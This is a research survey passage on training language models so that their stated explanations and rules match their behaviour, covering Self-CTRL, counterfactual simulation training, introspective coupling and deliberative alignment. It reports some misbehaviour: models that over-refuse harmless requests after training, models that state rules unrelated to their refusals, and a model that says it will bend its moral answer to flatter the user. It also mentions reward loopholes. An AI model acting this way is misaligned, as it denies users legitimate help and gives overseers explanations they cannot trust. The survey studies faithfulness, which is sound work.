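In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked what 7 + 8 is, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of conflict. *Generator–validator consistency* is how often a model endorses its own answers. The incoherence test in the potemkin study is a version of this measure.

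A model that endorsed every answer would be perfectly consistent. To keep such a model from scoring well, Li and colleagues sometimes asked for a deliberately wrong answer, which the model should then reject. In other tasks, they had it choose between two options in random order. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4's consistency averaged 76%, but ranged from 95% on factual questions to only 52% when an assigned persona conflicted with the task.

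Their training method keeps only the pairs in which the answer and the check agree, fine-tunes the model on them, and repeats. It raised the consistency of Alpaca-30B, an open model from 2023, from 60% to 93%. Without labelled data, it also improved the quality of the model's answers by 16% and the accuracy of its checks by 6.3%. Li and colleagues think this works because answers that pass the model's own check are more likely to be right. The filter can't remove an error that the model makes in both the answer and the check.

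*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) extends this from pairs to groups of statements. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. For example, a model that accepts the definition of slant rhyme should also accept that "time" and "lime" are not a slant rhyme. In this method, the model starts from a seed statement and writes others that follow from or contradict it. It estimates how likely each statement is to be true, then finds the most probable set of truth values that contains no contradiction and trains on the result.

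Suppose the seed is "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", and the model gives it a 60% chance of being true. It gives 20% to an implication, "The UK is famous for country music", and 90% to a contradiction, "Country music originated in the United States". If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the seed is false, the implication and contradiction can take their more likely values, false and true, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The model therefore marks the seed as false, even though it gave the seed alone a 60% chance of being true.

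This raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy at telling true claims from false ones from 71.7% to 83.5%, without labelled training data. But training on the seed statements alone reached 80.0%, so the implications and contradictions may have added little. Leaving out the check for contradictions gave 77.5%. The scores varied by 3 to 5 points between runs, so these smaller differences may be due to chance.

Both methods change the model's answers and check them against outside answer keys. Neither has the model explain a concept.

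### Simulatability

It is harder to check whether a paragraph of explanation matches a model's behaviour than whether an answer of 15 matches a verdict of "True". One approach is to measure the explanation's *simulatability*, which is how well it lets an outside judge predict what the model will do on other inputs.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure it by having a judge, usually another language model, predict the model's answer to a slightly changed question. The judge does this twice, first knowing only the model's answer to the original question and then with its explanation as well. The *normalised simulatability gain* (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

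NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the judge predicts 140 of 200 answers correctly without the explanations (an accuracy of 0.70) and 164 with them (0.82). The NSG is (0.82 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40, so the explanations removed 40% of the judge's errors. If the judge got only 128 right with the explanations (0.64), the NSG would be −0.06 / 0.30 = −0.20. A score of 1 means the explanations allow perfect prediction, 0 means they don't help, and a negative score means they mislead the judge. When the judge is nearly perfect without the explanations, the denominator is small and the score becomes noisy.

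Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The questions in each pair differed in at most two details. Without special training, the models' explanations had NSGs of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations of the same answer written by another model, even a stronger one.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five judges to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to do nothing and explained that it should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, contradicting the principle it had stated.

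Simulatability doesn't measure whether a model's behaviour is right. A model that called every rhyme a slant rhyme, and said so in its explanations, would be easy to predict but wrong about perfect rhymes.

### Self-CTRL

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trains models directly on this kind of agreement. The method samples an explanation e and a behaviour y from the two separate prompts, scores the pair with φ, and adjusts the weights to raise the average score by minimising the loss L = −E[φ(e, y)], where E is the average over sampled pairs.

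It does so with a *policy gradient*, a standard technique in reinforcement learning that makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The gradient splits into two parts:

∇L = −E[(∇ log p(y | x) + ∇ log p(e | q)) × φ(e, y)]

The term ∇ log p(y | x) is the direction in which to change the weights to make the behaviour y more likely, and ∇ log p(e | q) is the same for the explanation. Multiplying both by φ gives pairs that agree more influence than pairs that don't. Because the two terms are separate, the researchers can also use them one at a time, or mix them with a weight λ:

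L = λ × L(behaviour) + (1 − λ) × L(explanation)

Pres and colleagues call the method explanation training when λ = 0, which changes only the explanations, and behaviour training when λ = 1, which changes only the behaviour. They also tried λ = 0.5. In practice, the model writes 8 or 10 candidates at a time for the side being trained. The method compares each candidate with the model's most probable output on the other side and rewards the ones that score best.

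### Reporting the bias of a coin

In their first experiment, which measures agreement exactly, Pres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. In the behaviour prompt, they asked for 100 flips of a coin, and in the explanation prompt, they asked for a short program stating the coin's probabilities. They trained the model on both the flips and the correct program for 50 coins, and on flips alone for the other 50. They then used explanation training on 40 of the flips-only coins and held out the other 10.

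If the model's flips contain h heads and t tails and its program states a probability p of heads, the score is:

φ = (h × log p + t × log(1 − p)) / (h + t)

For 70 heads and 30 tails, stating a 0.7 probability of heads scores −0.61, stating 0.5 scores −0.69 and stating 0.3 scores −0.95. The score is highest when the stated probability matches the share of heads, so the model can learn to report its own bias without seeing the right answer.

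The researchers used R² to measure how closely the model's stated probabilities matched the share of heads in its flips. R² is 1 if the two are equal for every coin, and 0 if the stated probabilities do no better than giving the average share for every coin. On the 10 held-out coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A comparison model given the correct programs for all 90 other coins reached 0.62.

With only ten held-out coins, the close match with the comparison model means little. Before explanation training, R² was 0.24 on those ten and −0.23 on the other 40, even though both groups had gone through identical training. The rise from −0.23 to 0.65 on the 40 coins is stronger evidence that the method works, though those are the coins used in explanation training.

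This experiment tests only self-description. The researchers added a training term that kept the model's flips unchanged, so the model learned to report its biases without getting better at imitating the coins.

### Rules about refusing requests

In the second experiment, the explanations were rules in ordinary language. The explanation prompt asked the model to describe in two or three sentences how it handles a category of request, such as requests involving personal information, including what it would refuse to write. The behaviour prompts were actual requests from that category.

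No formula can determine whether a response follows such a rule, so the researchers used a jury of eight copies of the same model. Each copy had a different moral outlook in its prompt, such as utilitarianism or opposition to it. The score φ was the jurors' average probability that the response followed the rule. They expected a vague rule to divide the jury and score badly.

A model would be perfectly consistent if its stated rule was to refuse every request and it followed that rule. When training behaviour, the researchers therefore added a reward for engaging with a request unless the stated rule called for a refusal, and mixed in ordinary instruction training.

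Gemini 2.5 Flash read each rule and wrote new requests, some that the model should refuse under the rule and some that it should not. The researchers checked how often the model refused the ones it should. They also measured the NSG on 400 borderline requests, the failure rate on HarmBench (a collection of harmful requests), and refusals of harmless requests from real users.

| Measure | Before training | Explanation training | Both (λ = 0.5) | Behaviour training |
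|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused when its rule called for refusal | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| NSG | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.29 |
| Failure rate on harmful requests | 15% | Fell, but by less | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Refused harmless requests | 1% or 3% | 3% | 7% | 10% |

Pres and colleagues give two different starting rates for the last row.

Explanation training produced the rise from 36% to 92% largely by making the rules exclude less. In one example, a user asked the model to read university applicants' statements and point out minority candidates who might struggle with the programme's traditional values. The model's original rule excluded content that promotes discrimination, but it offered to help anyway. After explanation training it still offered to help, but its rule excluded only such things as detailed recipes for illegal explosives and instructions for suicide. The jury unanimously judged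 the model inconsistent before the training and consistent after it.

The jurors had instructions to vote no if a rule dealt with a different subject from the request, but they did not always do so. In another example, the request was about giving an AI assistant control over a company's priorities, and all eight jurors accepted the new rule even though it mentioned credit card hacking and suicide.

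Behaviour training led the model to refuse the admissions request. Its rule still excluded discriminatory content, so the model seems to have learned to apply its explanation.

### Whether behaviour training made the model follow its rule

The strongest evidence against that reading comes from one of the study's baselines. Pres and colleagues trained another copy of the model in the same way, except that the judge never saw a stated rule and only decided whether it would endorse the response. On Gemini's new requests, this copy did slightly better than the behaviour-trained model.

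The researchers suggest that models already have some usable knowledge of their own standards, and that a single sampled rule may be narrower than those standards. It could also be that both kinds of training made the model more cautious in general, which would make it refuse more of the requests that any sensible rule excludes. Behaviour training beat the baseline on the jury's score, 0.77 to 0.61 on validation requests, but the model had been trained to raise that score.

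The NSG of −0.29 is also hard to reconcile with a model that follows its rules. After behaviour training, Gemini could predict 78.5% of the model's responses to the borderline requests without seeing a rule, up from 73.0%. The NSG implies that its accuracy fell to about 72% with the rule. Pres and colleagues' main explanation is that a more predictable model leaves less for the rule to add, but that would only bring the NSG close to zero, not make it negative. They also suggest that the model may not follow its rules on new requests, which fits the negative value better.

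Some of the examples support the same conclusion. When a user asked the behaviour-trained model to draft the policy that gave an AI assistant control over a company's priorities, it refused on the grounds that the content would be harmful or unethical. Its rule for that category was to avoid claiming human-like consciousness, which is unrelated to the request. The jury still voted unanimously that the refusal followed the rule.

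The behaviour-trained model also became more cautious with harmless requests, refusing 10% of them, compared with 1% before training. The prompt to list preconditions had a similar but much larger side effect in the car wash study. Still, a 10% refusal rate on harmless requests is high for a general assistant.

Pres and colleagues also found that when they did not constrain the form of the rules, models often drifted towards stating "be safe" for every category. Such a rule may be accurate in some sense, but nobody could use it to predict a refusal. The researchers prevented this by using distinct categories, asking for concrete criteria and replacing a single judge with the jury.

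The researchers would have preferred jurors that predicted the response from the rule, as the coin score does. But the small models they used tended to judge whether a response was good, so the researchers instead asked them whether it complied with the rule. They call this the biggest limitation. Almost any helpful response will comply with a narrow rule that permits almost everything, even though the rule doesn't predict that response.

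The method worked much less well on Qwen3-8B, which complied with most requests from the start. Few examples tested its rules on requests the model should refuse, so a vague rule scored as well as a precise one, and the NSG hardly improved. Consistency training therefore needs examples on both sides of a rule, just as a fair test of a concept needs paired controls.

The Llama figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the training settings using a small part of the test that showed the rise from 36% to 92%, and they used a single random seed.

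### Counterfactual Simulation Training

The same approach can apply to a chain of thought. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning from which a judge could predict their answers to changed questions. In their main test, they added a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The changed question was the same one without the cue. If the model chose B only because of the cue, it should say so in its reasoning, so that the judge can predict a different answer without the cue.

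The training repeats these steps:

1. Create pairs of questions, either by adding cues or by having a language model write related questions.
2. Have the model answer both questions in each pair.
3. Ask the judge to predict the second answer from the first question, its answer and the reasoning.
4. If the reasoning misleads the judge, have the model rewrite it, with up to ten attempts.
5. Train the model on the reasoning that worked and against the reasoning that didn't.

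The last step uses the following loss, where p(good) is the probability that the model gives to reasoning that worked and p(bad) the probability it gives to reasoning that failed:

L = −R × log p(good) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(bad) + ε)

The first term makes the good reasoning more likely and the second makes the bad reasoning less likely. The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the judge compared with the answer alone, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite.

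Hase and Potts scored the cue tests with the *G-mean*, the square root of (share of real influences caught) × (1 − false alarm rate), instead of accuracy. The training cues changed the answers of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to MMLU questions only 35% of the time, so a judge that never suspected a cue would be right 65% of the time but have a G-mean of 0.

Training raised the G-mean on the cue tests by about 35 points, with gains of 31 to 48 points across four datasets. The researchers also tried prompts that told Qwen3-235B to reason exhaustively, defined faithful reasoning or described the test, but training beat the best of these by 25 points. Training beat asking gpt-oss-120b for more or less reasoning by 35 points.

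On the more general questions that a language model had written, the judge's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. In two of the four datasets, the rise came from changes in the model's answers, since the judge improved just as much without the reasoning. There was no gain on MMLU questions.

The gains also did not extend to cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. For these, the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer. Training on cues did not help with the general questions either. The models seem to have learned to report one kind of influence rather than to explain themselves better in general.

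Hase and Potts do not try to stop the model from following cues. In one example, a user said she had eaten the last doughnut, which her husband was saving, and asked whether this was morally unacceptable. She added that she thought it was not. After training, gpt-oss-120b wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, so it would answer yes, but that it would adjust its answer to match her opinion. It then answered no. The reasoning had become honest about the influence of her opinion, but the model still did not apply the standard it had just stated. The example does not show whether such reasoning drives the answer.

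### Introspective coupling

Researchers usually collect a model's explanations once, before training the model on them. But the training also changes the model's behaviour, so the model may end up describing how it behaved before training.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this need not happen. In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B answered exam questions that contained a hint such as "Hint: A". They also asked it how its answer would change without the hint. If the snapshot answered A with the hint and B without it, the correct explanation was that the answer would change to B. The training loss combines two terms:

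L = explanation error + λ × KL(original behaviour ‖ current behaviour)

Here λ is a different weight from the one in Self-CTRL. The *KL divergence* measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the snapshot, so the second term keeps the model's behaviour close to where it started.

The behaviour still drifted a little, so some of the fixed explanations no longer described the trained model. When the old and new behaviours needed different explanations, the model's own explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals. Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*. It disappeared when they removed the KL term. Without that term, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new, and the model agreed with the snapshot on only about 54% of the training questions,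 compared with 86% when the term was included.

One possible explanation is that the new behaviour was easier to describe. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B to explain the new model. The copy got 78.5% of the explanations right, the same as the new model had scored on the snapshot's explanations and well below the 88% that the new model scored on its own behaviour.

They also looked for the link inside the model with activation patching, copying hidden states from one question into another and measuring how much each patch changed the answer and the explanation. Across layers and positions, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the KL term, 0.53 in the one trained without it, and 0.20 in the untrained model. This suggests that the answer and the explanation came to rely on the same internal states. The evidence is weaker for the answer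 that the model gives without the hint, where the effects were correlated only for patches in one direction.

Coupling depends on more than keeping behaviour near its starting point. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues rewrote the explanations at every step so that a chosen share fitted the model's current behaviour. Coupling appeared when that share was at least 70% and disappeared at 60%, although the model stayed equally close to the snapshot throughout. Explanations from Llama 3.1 8B also produced coupling, even though they agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time, but the trained model's accuracy in describing itself fell from 88% to 69%.

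Other results do not fit this account. A higher learning rate moved the model further from the snapshot but strengthened the coupling, while a more limited form of fine-tuning kept the model closer but produced no coupling. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully know when the effect occurs.

Their experiments test only self-description. The KL term discourages any change in the answers, including improvements. A model that follows misleading hints will learn to report that it follows them, and more effective training will make that report more reliable.

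### Explanations that draw on the same words

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, instead measure agreement by comparing how much each word in a question influences the model's answer and the explanation it writes afterwards. They use *feature attribution*, which gives each word a number for its influence on an output, and rank the words once for the answer and once for the explanation. The *Spearman correlation* between the two rankings is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

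The model wrote five explanations for each question. The researchers then trained it on the ones with the highest and lowest correlations, using *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model to prefer the better of two outputs. On a set of common-sense questions, the average correlation for Llama 3.1 8B rose 13%, from 0.182 to 0.206. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best explanations alone lowered it to 0.107, so the model needed the bad examples too. Accuracy changed by no more than about 1.5%.

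The gain is real but small, and it barely appeared in another model, Qwen2.5 7B, where the score of the worst explanations rose from 0.1083 to 0.1087. Training with one attribution method also did not help much when the researchers measured influence with another. The two main methods agreed on which explanations are best about as often as chance would produce. They picked the same best explanation out of five about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Admoni and colleagues describe this agreement as moderate.

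This study also tests self-description. The explanation comes after the answer, so it can't improve the answer. The correlation was about the same for right and wrong answers.

### Which studies test application

| Method | What the training changes | What the tests show about application |
|---|---|---|
| Generator–validator consistency | Answers and the model's checks of them | Answers become more accurate, but the model explains no concept |
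| Deductive closure training | Judgements of factual claims | Judgements become more accurate, but about facts and not concepts |
| Self-CTRL, behaviour training | Responses | The model acts on its own rule more often, but no more than without seeing the rule in training |
| Self-CTRL, explanation training | Stated rules | Self-description only |
| Counterfactual Simulation Training | Mostly the reasoning text | Self-description only |
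| Introspective coupling | Explanations | Self-description only |
| Preference training on attributions | Mostly explanations | Self-description only |

Behaviour training is the only one of these methods that trains a model to act on its own explanation, but that explanation is a rule the model made up. Nobody else can say what the right rule is, so a consistent model might be following a bad one. Concepts such as Nash equilibrium and slant rhyme have definitions that don't depend on the model. Researchers could fix a correct definition of such a concept in advance, so that training could reach agreement only by changing the answers.

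## Training models to use stated definitions and principles

Three training signals might teach a model to use a definition that researchers fixed in advance. The table shows an invented example of each.

| Training signal | What the model sees | What it has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reading definitions | A passage that defines slant rhyme and uses the term later | To predict the words of the passage |
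| Practising with definitions | "A *zellow* is a pair of words with the same vowel but different final consonants. Are 'time' and 'mine' a zellow?", then the answer | To answer from the stated definition, since nothing else explains what a zellow is |
| Explaining on the way to an answer | A question about "time" and "lime", with a reward if the model explains its reasoning and then answers correctly | To write explanations that lead to right answers |

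Unlike a prompt, training can have effects that last, so a gain might remain when nobody writes a definition at answer time.

### Copying an example or applying a rule

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares reading with practice, using a puzzle in which copying an example gives a different answer from applying a rule.

The prompt shows what four endings mean by attaching each to a made-up word: *-il* for small, *-or* for big, *-um* for one and *-nak* for many. It then gives three of the four combinations. One small gib is *gib-il-um*, many small voks are *vok-il-nak*, and one big zud is *zud-or-um*. The model has to supply the fourth combination, the word for many big wugs.

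Combining the endings for "big" and "many" gives *wug-or-nak*, the correct answer. The closest example is the big zud, and a model that reuses its endings gets *wug-or-um*. The words and endings change with every prompt, so a model can't memorise them. The main measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers:

P(copy) = p(copied form) / (p(copied form) + p(correct form))

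If a model gives *wug-or-um* a probability of 0.06 and *wug-or-nak* 0.02, P(copy) is 0.75. Yang and colleagues tested 17 models. Six scored 0.70 or more, eight scored 0.30 or less, and three fell in between. The table shows six of the 17. Guessing would score 25% in the third column.

| Model | P(copy) | Correct form ranked first of four | Correct form written unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.86 | 1% | 0% |
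| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Pythia 12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B applied the rule. Choosing the right form was also easier than writing it. OLMo-2 7B usually ranked the correct form first, but on 63% of prompts it wrote only one of the two endings.

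To test which part of the prompt controlled the answer, Yang and colleagues blocked the models from using selected words. When Pythia 2.8B could not use the last ending of the closest example, its preference switched from the copied form to the correct one. Qwen3 8B's preference switched the other way when it could not use the word "many" in the question.

Models seem to acquire these abilities in stages. In OLMo-2 7B, the requested word began to matter more than the closest example after 336 to 630 billion tokens of training. The model began to choose the correct form more often than chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, but rarely wrote that form unaided until 3.6 trillion.

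### Reading definitions and practising with them

Yang and colleagues then trained SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model that mostly copied, on a billion more tokens. In some runs, they replaced 3% of the ordinary text with passages from real documents that define a term and later use it. In another, they replaced the same share with synthetic documents that define endings, ask for a combination and give the answer.

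| Text that replaced 3% of the training data | P(copy) afterwards | Correct form written unaided |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.84 | 1.3% |
| Real passages that define and use a term | About 0.84 | 1.3% |
| Documents that define endings, then query them | 0.006 | 99.4% |

The real passages made no difference, even with a dictionary-style entry in front of them. With the synthetic documents, the model already wrote the correct form 56% of the time after 50 million tokens of training, only about 1.5 million of which came from those documents. Its ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed.

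Two experiments on a smaller, 360-million-parameter version of the model help to explain why. In the first, the researchers penalised the model for drawing on the closest example's ending. This almost eliminated the link to that ending in the parts of the network that favoured copying, but the model still never wrote the correct form. In the second, every combination that a training document asked for also appeared elsewhere in the document, on a different word. The model learned about as well as when it had to work out an unseen combination. The benefit came from answering questions from temporary definitions, even when the model could have found the endings elsewhere.

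The main comparison is confounded, though, because the synthetic documents have the same dictionary-and-question layout as the test, with different words and endings, and the real passages do not. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not isolate which property of the documents mattered. Training on the real passages did not work for this puzzle, but a model might learn something from reading definitions that the puzzle does not measure.

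The benefits did not spread to other tasks that require combining rules, and scores on the five outside tests changed by no more than 3 percentage points. When the researchers trained five larger models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on the synthetic documents, all five wrote the correct form at least 91% of the time, but none met their standard for improvement on other tasks. OLMo-2 7B lost 17 to 22 points on a test of turning commands into actions.

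The trained models answer without first writing a definition, so the gain does not depend on writing one. They still need the definitions in the prompt, because the endings have no meaning without them.

### Exercises written from real documents

For the second, more varied kind of practice material, a language model rewrote passages from real documents as short exercises, each with a question that could be answered only from the definitions in the exercise. In one exercise, California was called Wisconsin, Wisconsin was called Washington and Washington was called California, and the task was to give California's new name. Another used a small invented vocabulary in which *silka* meant respect.

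Yang and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on 57 million tokens of these exercises and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on the original documents. They tested both on sorting texts from three datasets, none of them included in the exercises, into categories. They replaced the category names with made-up symbols, so the models had to work out from the prompt what each symbol meant.

| Dataset | Gain with made-up labels, SmolLM2-1.7B | Gain with made-up labels, SmolLM3-3B |
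|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question) | +17.6 points | +14.4 points |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | +17.2 points | Not counted |
| Yahoo (topics of user questions) | +3.7 points | +6.1 points |

The smaller model also improved on all three datasets when the researchers swapped the real labels, so that each name stood for a different category. Ordinary fine-tuning did not help on a similar test, in which Mishra and colleagues reassigned codebook definitions, so practice with changing definitions seems to teach something that labelled examples do not.

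Some of that skill may be the ability to learn from examples rather than from definitions. One type of exercise gives the rule only through labelled passages, so the model has to infer what each label means. A test that stated every definition would show how much of the gain carries over to stated definitions.

The exercises did not help with the puzzle about made-up words. The model still copied as often as before and almost never wrote the correct form. Scores fell slightly on some tests of relational reasoning, which also depend on facts given in the prompt. SmolLM2-1.7B lost 5.3 points on one of these tests and 2.7 on CLUTRR, a test of working out family relationships from a story. It gained about 3.5 points on a test of inferring rules for lists of numbers.

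Yang and colleagues conclude that models carry over from training the particular way of using the prompt that was rewarded. Practice at combining endings or following assigned labels improves that same skill. Their results fit this, but it's hard to tell in advance which tasks use the prompt in the same way. Following an assigned label and working out a family relationship could both be described as "using facts stated in the prompt", yet one improved and the other got worse. For the potemkin concepts, this suggests that exercises on slant rhyme might not improve a model's handling of Nash equilibrium.

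### Definitions compressed into one token

Reading definitions can change a model's behaviour if the model already knows the concept. Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, tested this by adding a new token to Llama 3.1 8B and training only its *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the network.

One method represents a concept with a new token. It replaces the concept's name with the token in several definitions, then adjusts the token's embedding until the model predicts the definitions as well as possible. The embedding can't store each definition word for word, so it has to capture something they have in common. The token can then stand in for the concept in a prompt, as in "Do not generate [token]".

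In the first test, the concept was hallucination, meaning a plausible but false answer. The training text had 20 paragraphs that used the word 102 times. Sastre and Rosá then asked the model 1,000 factual questions, with different instructions:

| Instruction | Correct | Hallucinated | Declined to answer | Correct among answers attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
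| Avoid hallucinations (the word alone) | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% | 44.8% |
| Avoid hallucinations, with all the definitions | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% | 44.8% |
| Avoid [token] | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
| Generate [token] | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% | 34.6% |

As expected, telling the model to avoid the token reduced hallucinations, and telling it to generate the token increased them. But no instruction made the model better at judging which answers were false. When told to avoid the token, it answered fewer questions, so it gave fewer correct answers as well as fewer hallucinated ones. The full definitions worked no better than the word "hallucinations", whose meaning the model had evidently already learned.

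The second concept was *recasting*, in which a language teacher corrects a learner's mistake by repeating the sentence correctly. The model played an English tutor and replied to 306 answers by Uruguayan schoolchildren, 215 of which contained mistakes. The other 91 had no mistakes to correct and served as controls.

| Instruction | Recast an answer with a mistake | Left a correct answer alone | Average of the two |
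|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3% | 92.3% | 57.8% |
| Use recasting (the word alone) | 16.7% | 29.7% | 23.2% |
| Use recasting, with all the definitions | 94.0% | 9.9% | 51.9% |
| Use [token] | 62.3% | 46.2% | 54.2% |

The definitions produced the most recasts, but they led the model to recast almost every answer, including those with no mistakes. The instruction to list preconditions in the car wash study had a similar effect. The token produced fewer recasts and fewer unnecessary corrections. If half the answers contained mistakes, neither method would do better than giving no instruction. The token interfered less with the rest of the task. The model asked a follow-up question 98% of the time with the token and 63% with the definitions.

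Sastre and Rosá also trained tokens for the Eiffel Tower and for the "Austral Tower", an invented landmark in Montevideo with a 35-page fictional article. The model answered basic questions about the Eiffel Tower correctly. For the Austral Tower, it got the general idea of a famous tower in Uruguay but made up names, dates and heights. So the method seems better at evoking a concept the model already knows than at teaching a new one, and it would probably be a poor way to teach a model a contract's own definitions.

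A concept token preserves some of a definition's effect when the definition's text is no longer in the prompt. The token itself must still be in the prompt, so it works more like a shortened definition than a lasting change in what the model knows.

### Rewarding explanations that lead to right answers

In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a well-known forerunner of methods that train models on their own explanations. The model writes reasoning and an answer for each training question, and the method keeps the reasoning only if the answer is right. When the answer is wrong, the model is given the correct one as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. The model is then fine-tuned on the kept reasoning, and the process repeats. On common-sense questions, this brought a model with 6 billion parameters roughly level with one about 30 times larger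 that had been trained to answer directly. Because the method checks only the answer, faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer stays in the training data.

Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) apply a similar idea to labels with definitions in *SMARTER*. Small open models read a social media post and the definition of each label, such as hateful, offensive or normal, then explain their choice and give a label. For each training post, a model writes one explanation for the right label and one for each wrong label. The researchers then use direct preference optimisation to train the model to favour the explanation for the right label.

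Training with explanations on 256 posts per label raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 on one dataset from 0.58 to 0.64. A copy trained on all the available data to give only labels reached 0.72. Training with explanations scored higher than label-only training on the second dataset (0.69 against 0.62) and lower on the third (0.60 against 0.67). Beating a model trained on many times more data is a good result on the second dataset, but the comparison changes both the amount of data and the use of explanations. The preferred and rejected explanations also argue for different labels, so the model could learn which label to prefer without learning to reason from the definitions.

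The definitions stayed in the prompt and the models explained every label, so these scores don't show what would remain without either.

### Writing knowledge for a frozen model

When the same model writes both the explanation and the answer, a reward for a right answer doesn't show whether the explanation helped. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) use two models. One writes the knowledge, and the other, which is *frozen* (not updated during training), uses it to answer.

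The questions require two or more facts, such as finding who directed a film and then where that person was born. The prompt supplies up to ten related facts as *triples* of subject, relation and object, and the researchers remove any triple that contains the answer. The first model adds the missing facts as new triples. The frozen model then answers from all the triples, and the first model receives this reward:

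reward = 0.6 × exact match + 0.4 × F1, plus a bonus or penalty for format

F1 measures how much the words in the answer overlap with those in the correct one. If the correct answer is "New York City" and the frozen model writes "New York", the exact match is 0 and F1 is 0.8, so the reward is 0.32. Ying and colleagues call this stage *priming*. In a second stage, *reasoning*, the first model learns to write a chain of thought and then answer the questions itself.

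The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of questions, by how it was trained and what it writes before answering.

| Training | Written before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 24.4% |
| Priming | New triples | 31.3% |
| Priming | Nothing | 27.4% |
| Reasoning without priming | Chain of thought | 27.1% |
| Priming, then reasoning | Chain of thought | 33.1% |
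| Priming, then reasoning | New triples and chain of thought | 33.2% |

Priming added 6.9 points when the model wrote new triples for the frozen model, and 2.9 points when the primed model answered directly. So about two-fifths of the gain remained without written knowledge. After both stages, the triples gave almost no improvement over chain of thought alone, but no comparison tests the fully trained model when it answers without writing anything first.

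Without training, asking the model to write triples raised accuracy on one of the three question sets only from 27.2% to 27.6%. After priming, accuracy with the same request was 33.1%. A model that gains little from writing down what it knows, as in define-first prompting, may therefore need training in what to write.

The reward does not stop the first model from putting the answer in a triple for the frozen model to find. Ying and colleagues report that at least 80% of the new triples came from the model's own knowledge, but GPT-4o judged this by checking whether the supplied triples implied the new one, so an invented fact would also count as the model's own knowledge. In separate tests, the primed model was better than an untrained model ten times its size at completing factually correct triples, which is stronger evidence that it had learned to recall facts.

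The method's gain over good prompts was smaller on other kinds of question. After training on one question set, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 38.9% on four new sets, compared with 38.2% for recitation, which needs no training. All the questions concern facts, so the study does not test whether the method helps a model apply a concept.

### Reasoning from written principles

Developers want models to follow general principles in situations that nobody anticipated. OpenAI's method for this is called deliberative alignment. According to *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company trained its o-series reasoning models on the text of its safety policies and trained them to reason about the relevant policy before answering.

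A model with the policy in its prompt generates the training data by writing reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. This can be the model in training or a different one (*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, 2026). The model in training is given only the user's request and learns to produce the reasoning and the answer, so it has to recall the policy from its weights. A second stage rewards answers that comply with the policy.

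*Deliberative Alignment* (2024) reports that its method made models more resistant to attempts to get around the rules, less likely to refuse harmless requests, and better behaved on unfamiliar kinds of request. The model writes out the rule from memory when it answers, instead of being given it. If it recalls the rule wrongly, or the rule has changed, it reasons from the wrong rule. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) argues that memorising a fixed policy is inflexible when different applications need different rules.

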